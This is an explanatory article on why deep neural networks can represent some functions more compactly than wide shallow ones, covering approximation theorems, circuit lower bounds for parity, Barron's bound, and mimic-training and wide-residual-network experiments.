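# Depth versus width in neural networks: why layers can represent patterns more efficiently, and how the debate developed

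## What depth, width and efficient representation mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, for instance the brightness values of a photograph into a score for "cat". It does this in layers. Each layer is a row of simple units called neurons, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. An engineer can enlarge a network by adding layers, which makes it deeper, or by adding neurons to the layers, which makes it wider. The debate over depth and width is about which of the two helps more. A network of reasonable size may need many layers to capture some patterns, but whether those layers are worth the difficulty they cause in training is a separate question.

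A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a bias, and passes the sum z through a fixed activation function σ. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most theorems about depth concern one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and leaves positive z unchanged. Without an activation function, a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

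The rows between input and output are the hidden layers. Depth is the number of hidden layers, and width is the number of neurons in one of them.

### A network worked out by hand

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum can compute it. If f(x₁, x₂) = ax₁ + bx₂ + c did, then f(0,0) + f(1,1) and f(1,0) + f(0,1) would both equal a + b + 2c, but exclusive-or requires the first total to be 0 and the second to be 2. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, make the same point by drawing the four input pairs as the corners of a square, where no straight line separates the two corners that should give 1 from the two that should give 0.

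One hidden layer of two ReLU neurons is enough:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron outputs the number of inputs that are on. The second is positive only when both are on. In that case the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 1, so subtracting the second twice gives 0. This network has depth 1, width 2 and nine parameters: two weights and a bias for each hidden neuron, and two weights and a bias (here zero) for the output. Mukherjee and Talukdar draw a different solution of the same shape, using older threshold neurons that output only 0 or 1. One hidden neuron computes "at least one", the other computes "not both", and the output neuron checks that both conditions hold. In both versions, the hidden layer transforms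 the inputs so that a single output neuron can compute the answer.

Authors count the layers of a network with one hidden layer differently. Mukherjee and Talukdar count only the hidden layer, so they call it a one-layer network. Peyré (2026), in *From MLP universality to ConvNet Universality*, counts two layers, one for the weights from input to hidden and one for the weights from hidden to output. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, also count the input row, which makes three. All depths below are numbers of hidden layers, even where the original paper counts differently, so a theorem about "depth-2" networks usually appears as one about networks with a single hidden layer.

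### How size adds up

In a fully connected network every neuron receives every output of the row before it. With d inputs, L hidden layers of width w and one output, the number of parameters is

(d + 1)w + (L − 1)(w² + w) + (w + 1).

The first term counts the parameters in the first hidden layer, the middle term those in the remaining hidden layers, and the last term those in the output. (Exclusive-or has d = 2, w = 2 and L = 1, which gives 6 + 0 + 3 = 9.) In a network with many layers, the middle term is much larger than the others, and the total is about L·w². Doubling the depth therefore doubles the number of parameters, while doubling the width roughly quadruples it. For example, a network with 1,000 inputs and ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons has about 10 million parameters. With twenty layers of the same width, it has about 20 million. With ten layers of 2,000 neurons, it has about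 38 million, slightly less than four times as many because the number of inputs is unchanged.

The rule fails for a network with one hidden layer, because the middle term is zero and doubling the width only doubles the parameters. This slower growth matters when a theorem compares a very wide shallow network with a narrow deep one.

Today's language models are transformers, stacks of blocks that each contain several operations. Their depth is the number of blocks, and their width is the length of the vector that one block passes to the next. The same arithmetic applies to them. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives both parameters and computation as proportional to depth times the square of width.

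### The universal approximation theorem

If one hidden layer handles exclusive-or, how much else can it handle? In principle, nearly everything. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded region K of the input space, and let ε be any positive error, however small. If σ is continuous and is not a polynomial, then for some number n there are weights and biases such that

|f(x) − [a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ)]| < ε for every x in K.

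The expression in square brackets is a network with one hidden layer of n neurons. Each wᵢ is a neuron's list of weights, bᵢ is its bias, and aᵢ is its weight in the output.

The theorem took a few years to reach this form. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved it for continuous sigmoidal activations, which approach 0 at one end and 1 at the other. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved it for any activation that rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, even if it jumps. Neither result covers ReLU, which grows without limit. Leshno and colleagues then showed that the theorem holds exactly when the activation is not a polynomial, a condition ReLU meets. If σ is a polynomial of degree 3, for example, every neuron computes a polynomial of degree at most 3, and adding more neurons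 cannot raise the degree. The network also needs biases. As Peyré points out, a ReLU network without them always gives 0 when its inputs are all 0, so it cannot approximate even the constant function 1 near that point.

For a single input, the construction is a staircase. Suppose f is defined between 0 and 1 and its output changes by at most C times the change in its input (C is a Lipschitz constant of f). Mukherjee and Talukdar cut the interval into C/ε equal parts, rounded up, and give each part one neuron that switches from 0 to 1 at its left edge. Each neuron's output weight is the amount by which f has changed since the previous edge. The staircase stays within ε of f. With C = 5 and ε = 0.01, this takes 500 neurons.

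This method needs many more neurons as the number of inputs grows. The corresponding construction for d inputs cuts the region into small cubes of side δ and uses on the order of (1/δ)^d neurons, in two hidden layers. With δ = 0.1, that is about a hundred neurons for two inputs and ten billion for ten, and even a small photograph has thousands of inputs. These counts are for one crude method, and better-designed networks can need far fewer neurons for particular functions. But the theorem itself sets no limit on n. Hornik and colleagues acknowledged that their results did not address how many units a given accuracy needs. Cybenko suspected, without proof, that most problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms" in a network with a single hidden layer. The case for depth starts from the question of whether more layers would reduce the number.

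The theorem is equally silent on training. It guarantees that suitable weights exist and gives no procedure for finding them from examples.

### Existence, training and generalisation

Hornik and colleagues argued from their theorem that if a network failed in some application, the cause had to be inadequate learning, too few hidden neurons, or the lack of any deterministic relation between inputs and targets. This was an early attempt to separate questions that people still conflate when they argue about depth. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, use the now-standard names for these questions. Expressiveness concerns whether a compact network for the function exists, optimisation whether simple training methods reach a good one, and generalisation whether the trained network is accurate on examples it has not seen.

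The exclusive-or network shows that training can fail to find a solution that exists. The nine parameters written out above compute the function exactly. The usual training methods reduce the error by adjusting each parameter according to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that parameter. Suppose that both hidden neurons start with weights −1, −1 and bias −1. Their sums are negative for all four input pairs, so both neurons output zero, and small changes to their weights don't alter this. The gradient for every weight in the network is therefore zero. Only the output bias can change, and if training minimises the squared error, the network ends up outputting ½ for every input.

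If we train on only the other three pairs, leaving out (1, 1), the network above fits them perfectly, but so does a network that outputs h₁ alone. On (1, 1), the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs 2. Hornik and colleagues proved more generally that, with suitable activations, n hidden neurons can reproduce any n examples exactly, even if the target values are random. A perfect fit to the training examples is therefore weak evidence that a network will be accurate on new ones.

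Statisticians express the same division as a sum of errors. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) sets out the usual way to split the gap between a trained network's expected error and the lowest error any predictor could achieve. The three parts are approximation error (even the best network of the given shape falls short), optimisation error (training missed the best fit to the examples) and generalisation error (performance on the examples differs from performance on data in general).

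A theorem that some function needs vastly more neurons at small depth concerns only the approximation error. As Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, approximation theory describes what networks can represent before training is considered. So a deep network that trains badly does not refute such a theorem, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the small deep network it shows to exist. A network represents a function if it computes it exactly, and approximates it if it stays within a stated error. Learning a function means finding such a network from examples.

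### Efficient by which measure

A representation is efficient if it is small, but size can be measured in several ways. Theorists mostly count neurons and look at how the count grows with the number of inputs, d. Growth like a fixed power of d is tolerable, but growth like 2^d is not, because with 50 inputs d⁴ is about 6 million and 2^d is over a quadrillion. The choice of measure hardly matters when the gap is that large, but it can decide the result for the modest differences between real networks. For example, a network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons has about 1.02 million parameters. A network with the same inputs and ten hidden layers of 320 neurons each has nearly as many parameters, about 0.96 million, but only about a third as many neurons.

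Counts of neurons and parameters ignore the size of the weights, which also affects what a network can represent. Two ReLU neurons can make a ramp, max(0, Az) − max(0, Az − 1), that rises from 0 to 1 over a length of 1/A. Multiplying A by ten makes the ramp ten times steeper without adding any neurons. Some proofs that shallow networks must be enormous therefore apply only to networks whose weights stay below a stated bound, while others, such as the one in Safran's *Every Layer Counts* (2026), allow weights of any size.

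For anyone running a network, memory and time matter more. A transformer with four times the layers and half the width has about the same number of parameters and needs about the same amount of computation. According to *Index SLM Technical Report*, the memory that training needs for intermediate results grows with layers times width, so it doubles. Time increases more, because the neurons in one layer can work simultaneously but each layer has to wait for the one before. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that the shortest possible time per token (a word or piece of a word) is proportional to the number of layers times the width to the power ⅔, so the deeper model would need about two and a half times as long on the same hardware. *Nemotron-Flash* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that deeper small language models were generally more accurate for their number of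 parameters, but not always for the time they took.

### The debate in order of date

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a network without a hidden layer can represent, and theorems from 1989 and 1993 showed that one hidden layer is enough in principle. For years afterwards, slow training and the fear of overfitting (a good fit to the training examples but poor accuracy on new ones) discouraged researchers from adding more layers. In 2014 Guido Montúfar and colleagues showed that the number of linear pieces in a ReLU network's function can grow exponentially with depth, and *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) proved that depth can save exponentially many neurons. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made networks of more than a hundred layers trainable that same year. In 2016 Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved that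 adding just a second hidden layer can save exponentially many neurons. For language models, Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that shape matters much less than total size, while Yi Tay and colleagues found in 2022 that deeper, narrower models transfer better to new tasks. In 2025 Fu and colleagues compared depths by elapsed time, and in August 2026 Safran proved that, at every fixed depth, one more hidden layer can bring an exponential saving.

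## The case for depth: later layers reuse earlier results

The argument for depth starts from ordinary algebra. The expression (a + b)(c + d)(e + f) takes three additions and two multiplications. Multiplying it out gives a sum of eight products, and each further bracket doubles that number. With twenty brackets, the compact form takes twenty additions and nineteen multiplications, while the expanded form has over a million products. People who favour depth compare a deep network to the compact form. An early layer computes a + b once, and later layers reuse the result. A network with one hidden layer is closer to the expanded form, because it has only one round of intermediate results, all computed directly from the inputs.

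Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, made this case when most popular methods were shallow. They mainly criticized kernel machines, which compare a new input with their training examples and take a weighted sum of the similarity scores. They accepted the universal approximation theorems, but objected to the number of units that a shallow architecture can need. They likened the outputs of the middle layers to the intermediate results of a calculation, and argued that a deep architecture saves units by taking more steps. Bengio (2009), in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, compared deep networks to "complicated propositional formulae re-using many sub-formulae". A tutorial from the same year, *Learning Deep Architectures* by Bengio and LeCun, adds that intermediate representations "allow sharing statistical strength", meaning roughly that examples of one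 pattern also help to train the parts that other patterns use. A milder version of the claim is still current. Mukherjee and Talukdar write that in many cases deeper networks reach the same accuracy with substantially fewer parameters.

One of the examples from 2007 is the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Computing it directly for N numbers takes N² multiplications, which can all happen at the same time. The fast Fourier transform works in log₂ N stages, each using the previous stage's partial sums, and takes ½N log₂ N multiplications. For 1,024 numbers, that is 5,120 multiplications instead of about a million. Every operation in both methods is linear, so the saving comes entirely from sharing partial results.

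Another example is adding two N-bit numbers. The usual method adds one column at a time and carries to the next, so it takes about N steps and a number of logic gates proportional to N. A two-level formula, which amounts to a lookup table, can need on the order of 2^N terms. Bengio and LeCun pointed out that in 2006 the largest such table on a single chip had only about 32 input bits. However, circuits with a small, fixed number of levels can add numbers of any length, using a number of gates that grows only as a fixed power of N. Theorists therefore needed a harder function to show that no fixed number of levels is enough.

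### Parity and circuits of fixed depth

The parity of a list of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For two bits, parity is the same as exclusive-or. For eight bits, we can compute it with a tree of 7 exclusive-or blocks in three levels. Four blocks take the bits in pairs, two combine the four results, and the last one combines the remaining two.

Now suppose we allow only an OR of ANDs, where each AND checks that certain bits are 1 and certain others are 0. Each AND has to check all eight bits, because flipping a bit it ignored would change the parity but not the AND's output. So each AND accepts exactly one pattern of bits, and because half of the 256 patterns have odd parity, the formula needs 128 ANDs. The tree works out the parity of the first four bits once, with three blocks, while the formula has to repeat each pattern of those bits eight times, once for each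 pattern of the last four that makes the overall parity odd.

For n bits, the tree needs n − 1 blocks and the formula needs 2^(n−1) terms. With 100 bits, the two-level formula has 2^99 terms, but a three-level circuit needs only about 11,000 gates. The circuit splits the bits into ten groups of ten, finds the parity of each group and combines the ten results.

Johan Håstad, in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits*, proved in 1986 how far extra levels can go. His circuits consist of AND and OR gates with any number of inputs each, and negation of an input is free. Suppose that there are L levels of gates between the inputs and the output gate. For every L, once n is large enough, a circuit that computes parity must have more than

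2^(c·n^(1/L)) gates, where c = (1/10)^((L+1)/L).

The constant c is 1/100 for L = 1 and approaches 1/10 as L grows. Known circuits need at most about n·2^(n^(1/L)) gates, so the bound has the right form. For a fixed number of levels, the number of gates grows exponentially in some root of n. The number of gates can stay within a fixed power of n only if the number of levels grows roughly as log n divided by log log n, which is slightly slower than the log₂ n levels of the tree.

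The proof removes levels one at a time. Håstad fixes most of the input bits at random. The circuit must then compute the parity of the remaining bits, or its negation, so the problem is still hard. Fixing these bits also simplifies the circuit. Where its two lowest levels form an AND of small ORs, we can almost always rewrite them as an OR of small ANDs without making the circuit much larger. The level above already consists of ORs, so the two levels of ORs merge into one. After enough rounds, only two levels remain, and every term must include every remaining bit.

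*On the correlation of parity and small-depth circuits* (Håstad, 2012) showed that small circuits of fixed depth do hardly better than tossing a coin at computing parity. For a circuit of size S, the share of inputs it gets right minus the share it gets wrong is at most 2 to the power of −n/(log S)^L, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

For every number of levels, the 1986 paper also constructs functions that have small circuits at that depth but need exponentially many gates with one level fewer. Bengio and LeCun inferred that most functions with a compact deep representation would need a very large shallow one. This goes further than the theorem, which covers only particular functions and does not show how common such functions are.

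### Why neurons needed their own proofs

A neural network with one hidden layer can compute parity with few neurons, so parity is not ideal evidence for deep networks. An AND gate can only check whether all its inputs are 1, but a neuron adds up its inputs, and parity depends only on their sum. For eight bits, the hidden layer has eight threshold neurons, each connected to every bit, and neuron i outputs 1 when the sum is at least i. The output neuron adds their outputs with weights that alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. If five bits are 1, the first five neurons output 1 and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If six bits are 1, the total is 0. So n bits take n hidden neurons rather than 2^(n−1). Bengio and LeCun themselves listed a version of this network with output weights of (−2)^i, which grow exponentially with the number of bits, but the alternating weights also work.

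ReLU neurons work as well. If s is the sum of the bits, then

max(0, s) − 2max(0, s − 1) + 2max(0, s − 2) − … − 2max(0, s − 7)

is the parity of eight bits, and its first two terms are the exclusive-or network from the previous section. This takes 8 neurons in one hidden layer. A tree with two ReLU neurons for each exclusive-or block takes 14 neurons in three hidden layers, so here the shallow network is the smaller one.

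Delalleau and Bengio, in *Shallow vs. Deep Sum-Product Networks* (2011), acknowledged that results about Boolean circuits might not carry over to networks that compute with continuous values. Bengio had suggested in 2009 that deep networks of sums and products could represent some polynomials more compactly, but without a proof, and the two of them supplied one. In a sum-product network each unit computes either the product of its inputs or a weighted sum of them. Their first family of functions alternates products and sums of two inputs at a time. With 16 inputs and all weights equal to 1, the function is

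(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄)(x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (x₉x₁₀ + x₁₁x₁₂)(x₁₃x₁₄ + x₁₅x₁₆).

The deep network for n inputs has n − 1 units, including the output. Multiplying the function out gives 2^(√n − 1) different products. A network with one hidden layer needs a separate unit for each of them, and because the weights are positive, no products can cancel.

| Inputs | Units in the deep network | Hidden units needed with one hidden layer |
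|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 8 |
| 64 | 63 | 128 |
| 256 | 255 | 32,768 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | about 2.1 billion |

At 16 inputs, the shallow network is smaller than the deep one. Its size grows exponentially, but it becomes the larger of the two only with more inputs.

In their second family, every unit takes all the outputs of the previous layer except one, so n − 1 units in the next layer reuse each intermediate result. With n inputs and 2i hidden layers, the deep network has 2in + 1 units. A network with one hidden layer needs at least (n − 1)^i, even if negative weights are allowed. For 10 inputs and 10 hidden layers, the deep network has 101 units and the shallow one needs at least 59,049.

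These proofs concern exact representation, and Delalleau and Bengio left open whether a much smaller shallow network could approximate the same functions. Their networks also use units that multiply their inputs, which ordinary neurons do not do directly. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* points this out and uses standard ReLU neurons in its own proof.

### Multiplying with smooth neurons

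Ordinary neurons can multiply indirectly if their activation function is smooth. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, do it with four neurons. Near zero, a smooth activation is a sum of powers, σ(z) = s₀ + s₁z + s₂z² + … If we add σ(z) and σ(−z), the odd powers cancel and what remains is a constant plus 2s₂z², so two neurons are enough to compute a square. Two squares give a product, because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. Therefore

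uv ≈ [σ(u + v) + σ(−u − v) − σ(u − v) − σ(v − u)] / 8s₂.

The higher powers cause an error, but it shrinks if we multiply the inputs by a small number λ and divide the result by λ². (If s₂ is zero, a bias can move the neuron to a point where the curve bends.) For example, when σ(z) = e^z and we multiply 3 by 2, the four neurons give 6.13 with λ = 0.1 and 6.001 with λ = 0.01. We can make the error as small as we like without adding a neuron, although the output weights become very large. Lin and colleagues note that practical training cannot reach arbitrarily large weights, but that shrinking the inputs about tenfold works reasonably well.

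A single hidden layer can multiply n numbers using 2^n neurons, one for each choice of signs in ±x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± xₙ. Each neuron's output weight is positive if its sum has an even number of minus signs and negative otherwise. In the Taylor series of the output, any term that lacks one of the variables cancels, because changing that variable's sign leaves the term unchanged but reverses its weight. The lowest-order term left is a multiple of x₁x₂…xₙ. For n = 2, this is the four-neuron formula.

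Lin and colleagues proved that no smaller hidden layer is enough, but only for networks whose power series matches the product up to degree n. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017) removed this restriction in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*. They proved that if the coefficients s₀ through s₂ₙ are all nonzero, a single hidden layer needs exactly 2^n neurons to approximate the product arbitrarily closely, while a deep network needs at most 4n.

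For 20 inputs, one hidden layer needs 2^20 = 1,048,576 neurons. A tree of pairwise products needs 19 multiplications, so 76 neurons, plus two that copy a leftover number to the next layer. Trees with larger groups lie in between, since multiplying a group of b numbers takes 2^b neurons:

| Hidden layers | How the 20 inputs are grouped | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 20 at once | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | five groups of 4, then the 5 results | 112 |
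| 3 | groups of 2 or 3 in each layer | 76 |
| 5 | pairs in each layer | 78 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the second hidden layer, but more layers matter when there are more inputs. With 100 inputs, two hidden layers that use ten groups of ten need 11,264 neurons, while a tree of pairs needs about 400. In general, Rolnick and Tegmark show that k hidden layers suffice with on the order of n^((k−1)/k)·2^(n^(1/k)) neurons, which closely resembles the formula for parity circuits. They conjecture that this is essentially the best possible, but their lower bound covers only networks with one hidden layer.

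Powers of a single input show the reuse more directly than a tree does, because each result is used twice in the next multiplication. For example, x² times x² is x⁴, and x⁴ times x⁴ is x⁸. Rolnick and Tegmark prove that x^1000 takes 1,001 neurons in a network with one hidden layer and at most 70 in a deep network. This gap is much smaller than the gap for products of many inputs, because the shallow network's size grows only in proportion to the power.

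The figure of 2^n applies only when the error must be made arbitrarily small. A fixed tolerance can make the problem trivial. For example, if all 20 inputs lie between −½ and ½, their product is never larger than about a millionth, so a network that always outputs 0 is already that accurate. The inputs must also be continuous. If they are bits, their product is 1 only when all of them are 1, and Lin and colleagues point out that a single sigmoid neuron can compute this from their sum. The figure also doesn't apply to ReLU networks, which compute functions made of straight pieces and, at any depth, need more pieces to follow a curve more closely.

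The saving is also small unless many inputs are multiplied together. Multiplying four inputs takes 16 neurons in one hidden layer or 12 across two. According to Lin and colleagues, the polynomials that describe physical systems typically have degree 2 to 4.

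## The case for width: one broad hidden layer can be enough

Delalleau, Bengio, Rolnick and Tegmark chose functions for their proofs that a single hidden layer handles badly. People who favour width can reply that a single layer handles many other functions far more easily. Their main theorem, the universal approximation theorem, is also older than any of those proofs.

### Barron's theorem

The universal approximation theorem puts no limit on the number of neurons. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found one for a large class of functions. He described each function by its waves. Fourier analysis writes a function as a sum (in general an integral) of waves with different frequencies and strengths. Barron multiplied the strength of each wave by its frequency and added up the results:

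C = ∫ |ω| · |f̃(ω)| dω.

Here ω is a list of d numbers that gives a wave's direction and frequency, |ω| is the frequency, and |f̃(ω)| is the wave's strength. For example, 2cos(3x₁) + ½cos(10x₂) has C = 2·3 + ½·10 = 11. C is small for smooth, slowly changing functions and large for functions with strong, fast ripples.

Suppose that C is finite and that all inputs lie within a distance r of the origin. Then for every n there is a network with one hidden layer of n sigmoidal neurons whose mean squared error is at most

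(2rC)² / n.

The mean can be taken over any probability distribution of inputs in that region. For the function above and r = 1, the bound is 484/n, so 48,400 neurons guarantee a mean squared error of at most 0.01. The formula does not include the number of inputs, whereas the construction with small cubes needed on the order of (1/δ)^d neurons. The result also holds for ReLU networks with at most twice as many neurons, because two ReLU neurons can form a ramp from 0 to 1, which is a sigmoidal function.

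Barron's proof treats the function as a sum of waves. Each wave varies in only one direction, so a staircase of step-shaped neurons along that direction can approximate it. The whole function is then a weighted average of infinitely many such neurons. Barron draws n of them at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and averages their outputs. As in an opinion poll, the expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, regardless of the size of the population. At least one possible sample must have a squared error no larger than this, so a network of n neurons with that accuracy exists.

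The hidden weights have to suit the particular function. Barron compared such networks with older methods that combine n fixed functions, such as polynomials, and adjust only the output weights. For any choice of n fixed functions, the worst squared error over all functions with the same bound on C falls no faster than (1/n)^(2/d), where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, halving this limit takes 1,024 times as many terms, while halving the network's error bound takes twice as many neurons.

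The strength of the theorem depends on C, which can grow with the number of inputs, d. For the bell curve e^(−|x|²/2), C is at most √d. With r = 1 the bound is then 4d/n, so the number of neurons only has to grow in proportion to d to keep the bound the same. If a function depends on its inputs only through one weighted sum, and the weight vector has a fixed length, C does not depend on d. But Barron warned that C is typically exponentially large in d for radial functions, which depend only on the distance from the origin, though the bell curve is an exception. With many inputs, there are far more directions for fast waves than for slow ones, so even weak fast waves can add up to a large C.

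*Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (Barron, 1994) added many products of one-input functions to the list. Multiplying such functions multiplies their total wave strengths. If each of 20 factors stays between −1 and 1 but has wave strengths that add up to 2, the strengths for their product add up to about a million. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so a huge C does not prove that one hidden layer fails. Still, Barron suggested that "more elaborate networks" than those with a single hidden layer might do better in some of these cases.

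The 1994 paper also covers learning from N examples. The total error is then at most of order

C²/n + (nd/N) log N.

The second term grows with n because more neurons mean more parameters to estimate from the same data. The best width is about C·√(N/(d log N)). With C = 10, d = 100 inputs and N = 1,000,000 examples, that is roughly 270 neurons if we ignore constant factors. This assumes that training finds the network with the best fit after a penalty for complexity. Barron showed in 1993 that one can build the network one neuron at a time and keep the 1/n rate, but he knew of no algorithm that provably did so in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

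### Training a shallow network on a deep one's outputs

Twenty years later, shallow networks were still less accurate than deep ones on most practical tasks. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014) tested whether this gap came from limits on what shallow networks can represent or from how researchers trained them.

Their main experiment used TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, to test how well networks recognise phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Each example describes a short stretch of sound with 1,845 numbers. The training set had 1.1 million examples from 462 speakers, and the test set had 24 speakers. The deep networks included an ordinary one with three hidden layers and a convolutional one. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of its input, so it can detect a pattern wherever it occurs.

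Ba and Caruana trained nine convolutional networks on labelled examples and averaged their outputs to form a "teacher". They then trained a network with one hidden layer on the training examples without the labels, minimising the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

The targets were the teacher's raw scores, before they were converted into probabilities. Scores of 10, 20 and 30 for three phonemes, for example, become probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995. A network trained on these probabilities would learn little except that the third phoneme is right. Training on the raw scores also teaches it how the teacher scored the other two. Ba and Caruana got better results with raw scores than with any other target they tried.

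Training very wide layers took weeks, so 250 linear units were placed between the inputs and the hidden layer to speed up training. These units have no activation function, so we can merge their weights with those of the hidden layer after training, and the network still has only one hidden layer.

| Network | Trained on | Parameters | Phone error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 neurons | labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
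| One hidden layer, 50,000 neurons | labels | 100 million | 23.0% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 neurons | labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons | labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Convolutional network | labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Average of nine convolutional networks (teacher) | labels | 125 million | 18.5% |
| One hidden layer, 8,000 neurons | teacher's scores | 12 million | 21.6% |
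| One hidden layer, 400,000 neurons | teacher's scores | 180 million | 20.0% |

When the targets were labels, using fifty times as many neurons brought no improvement. A single layer of 8,000 neurons trained on the teacher's scores did about as well as three layers with the same number of parameters. The mimic's lead of 0.3 points is small for a test on 24 speakers. Merging the mimic's linear units gives a network of exactly the same shape as the one that made 23.1% errors, so that network can compute any function the mimic computes. Better weights therefore existed for it, but ordinary training did not find them.

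Ba and Caruana attribute much of the difference to overfitting. When trained on labels, the shallow networks began to overfit before they became as accurate as the deep ones. The teacher's scores are easier to learn from, partly because they smooth out labelling errors and reflect uncertainty where a sound is ambiguous. The mimics also kept improving with better teachers, so there was little sign that they had reached the limit of what one layer could represent. Ba and Caruana conclude that depth "may make learning easier, but may not always be essential".

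This is strong evidence about representation on one task, but it did not make deep networks unnecessary. The method needs a deep teacher first, and the mimic needed about 14 times as many parameters as the convolutional network to come within half a point of it.

### The same experiment on images

Ba and Caruana also tried CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Shallow networks without convolution did badly, so they gave the mimic one convolutional layer. It classified 85.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 89.0% for its teacher. Urban, Geras and colleagues, including Caruana, found this result unconvincing in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016), because the mimic had about 30 times as many parameters as one of the deep networks that made up its teacher, and the teacher's accuracy was well below the best of the time.

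They repeated the experiment with a stronger teacher, the average of 16 networks with eight convolutional layers each, which reached 93.8% accuracy. They also held the mimics to fixed numbers of parameters. A shallow network might do badly only because its settings were wrong, so they ran an automatic search over learning rates, layer widths and other settings for every type of mimic. The table gives the accuracy of the best mimics. Each convolutional mimic also has one fully connected hidden layer.

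| Mimic | 1 million parameters | 10 million | 31.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No convolution, 1 hidden layer | 65.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| No convolution, 3 hidden layers | 66.8% | 73.0% | 73.9% |
| No convolution, 5 hidden layers | 66.4% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| 1 convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
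| 4 convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Urban and colleagues concluded that deep convolutional networks do need to be both deep and convolutional. Their largest mimic with one convolutional layer was slightly less accurate than their smallest with two, despite having over 30 times as many parameters.

Their conclusion differs from the earlier one mainly because the tasks differ. Convolution matters less for TIMIT, where experts had already designed the input features, than for raw images. Convolution also accounts for most of the gap in the table. Without it, going from one hidden layer to three gained less than four points, and five layers did worse than three. Depth made a clear difference only among the convolutional networks, where adding three more convolutional layers gained five to seven points.

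Mimicry still made up for some of the missing depth. A mimic with four convolutional layers and 10 million parameters reached 92.6% accuracy, close to the 92.8% of the best single network with eight. The same four-layer architecture reached only 91.75% when Urban and colleagues trained it on labels. With one convolutional layer, mimicry raised accuracy more, from 84.6% to 87.3%. So part of the advantage of deep networks on images does come from training, as Ba and Caruana had argued. The search could not rule out that a good shallow network exists but nobody has found a way to train it.

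### Wide residual networks

Wide, shallow networks can also be faster to train, because the neurons in one layer can all compute at the same time. In Ba and Caruana's experiments, the deep networks usually took 8 to 12 hours to train, while the shallow mimics reached similar accuracy in 1 or 2 hours, even though some of the mimics had more parameters.

By 2016, residual connections had made networks of a thousand layers trainable, and their designers had kept the layers narrow to limit the number of parameters. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) removed most of the layers and made the rest several times wider. The width of a convolutional layer is the number of different patterns it can detect at each position. Their experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

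| Convolutional layers | Width relative to the thin design | Parameters | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 1 | 10.2 million | 4.92% | 22.71% |
| 40 | 4 | 8.9 million | 4.53% | 21.18% |
| 16 | 8 | 11.0 million | 4.27% | 20.43% |
| 28 | 10 | 36.5 million | 4.00% | 19.25% |

The 40-layer network had slightly fewer parameters than the thin one, made fewer errors and trained eight times as fast. Even the 28-layer network, with more than three times as many parameters, trained 1.6 times as fast. (With smaller training batches, the thin network's error on CIFAR-10 fell to 4.64%, which is still higher than any of the wide ones.)

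Zagoruyko and Komodakis blamed the residual connections. These connections let the gradient pass around a block, so nothing forces the block to learn anything useful, and many blocks in a very deep network may contribute little. They cited an earlier experiment in which researchers switched off randomly chosen blocks during training. For a network of about 1,200 layers, this cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 7.93% to 4.91%. This result fits their explanation, but switching off blocks also reduces overfitting, which could also explain the improvement.

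These networks are wide only by comparison, and all of them have many more than one hidden layer. In a separate series of tests at eight times the original width, going from 16 layers to 22 cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 4.81% to 4.38%, but going to 40 layers raised it again to 4.66%.

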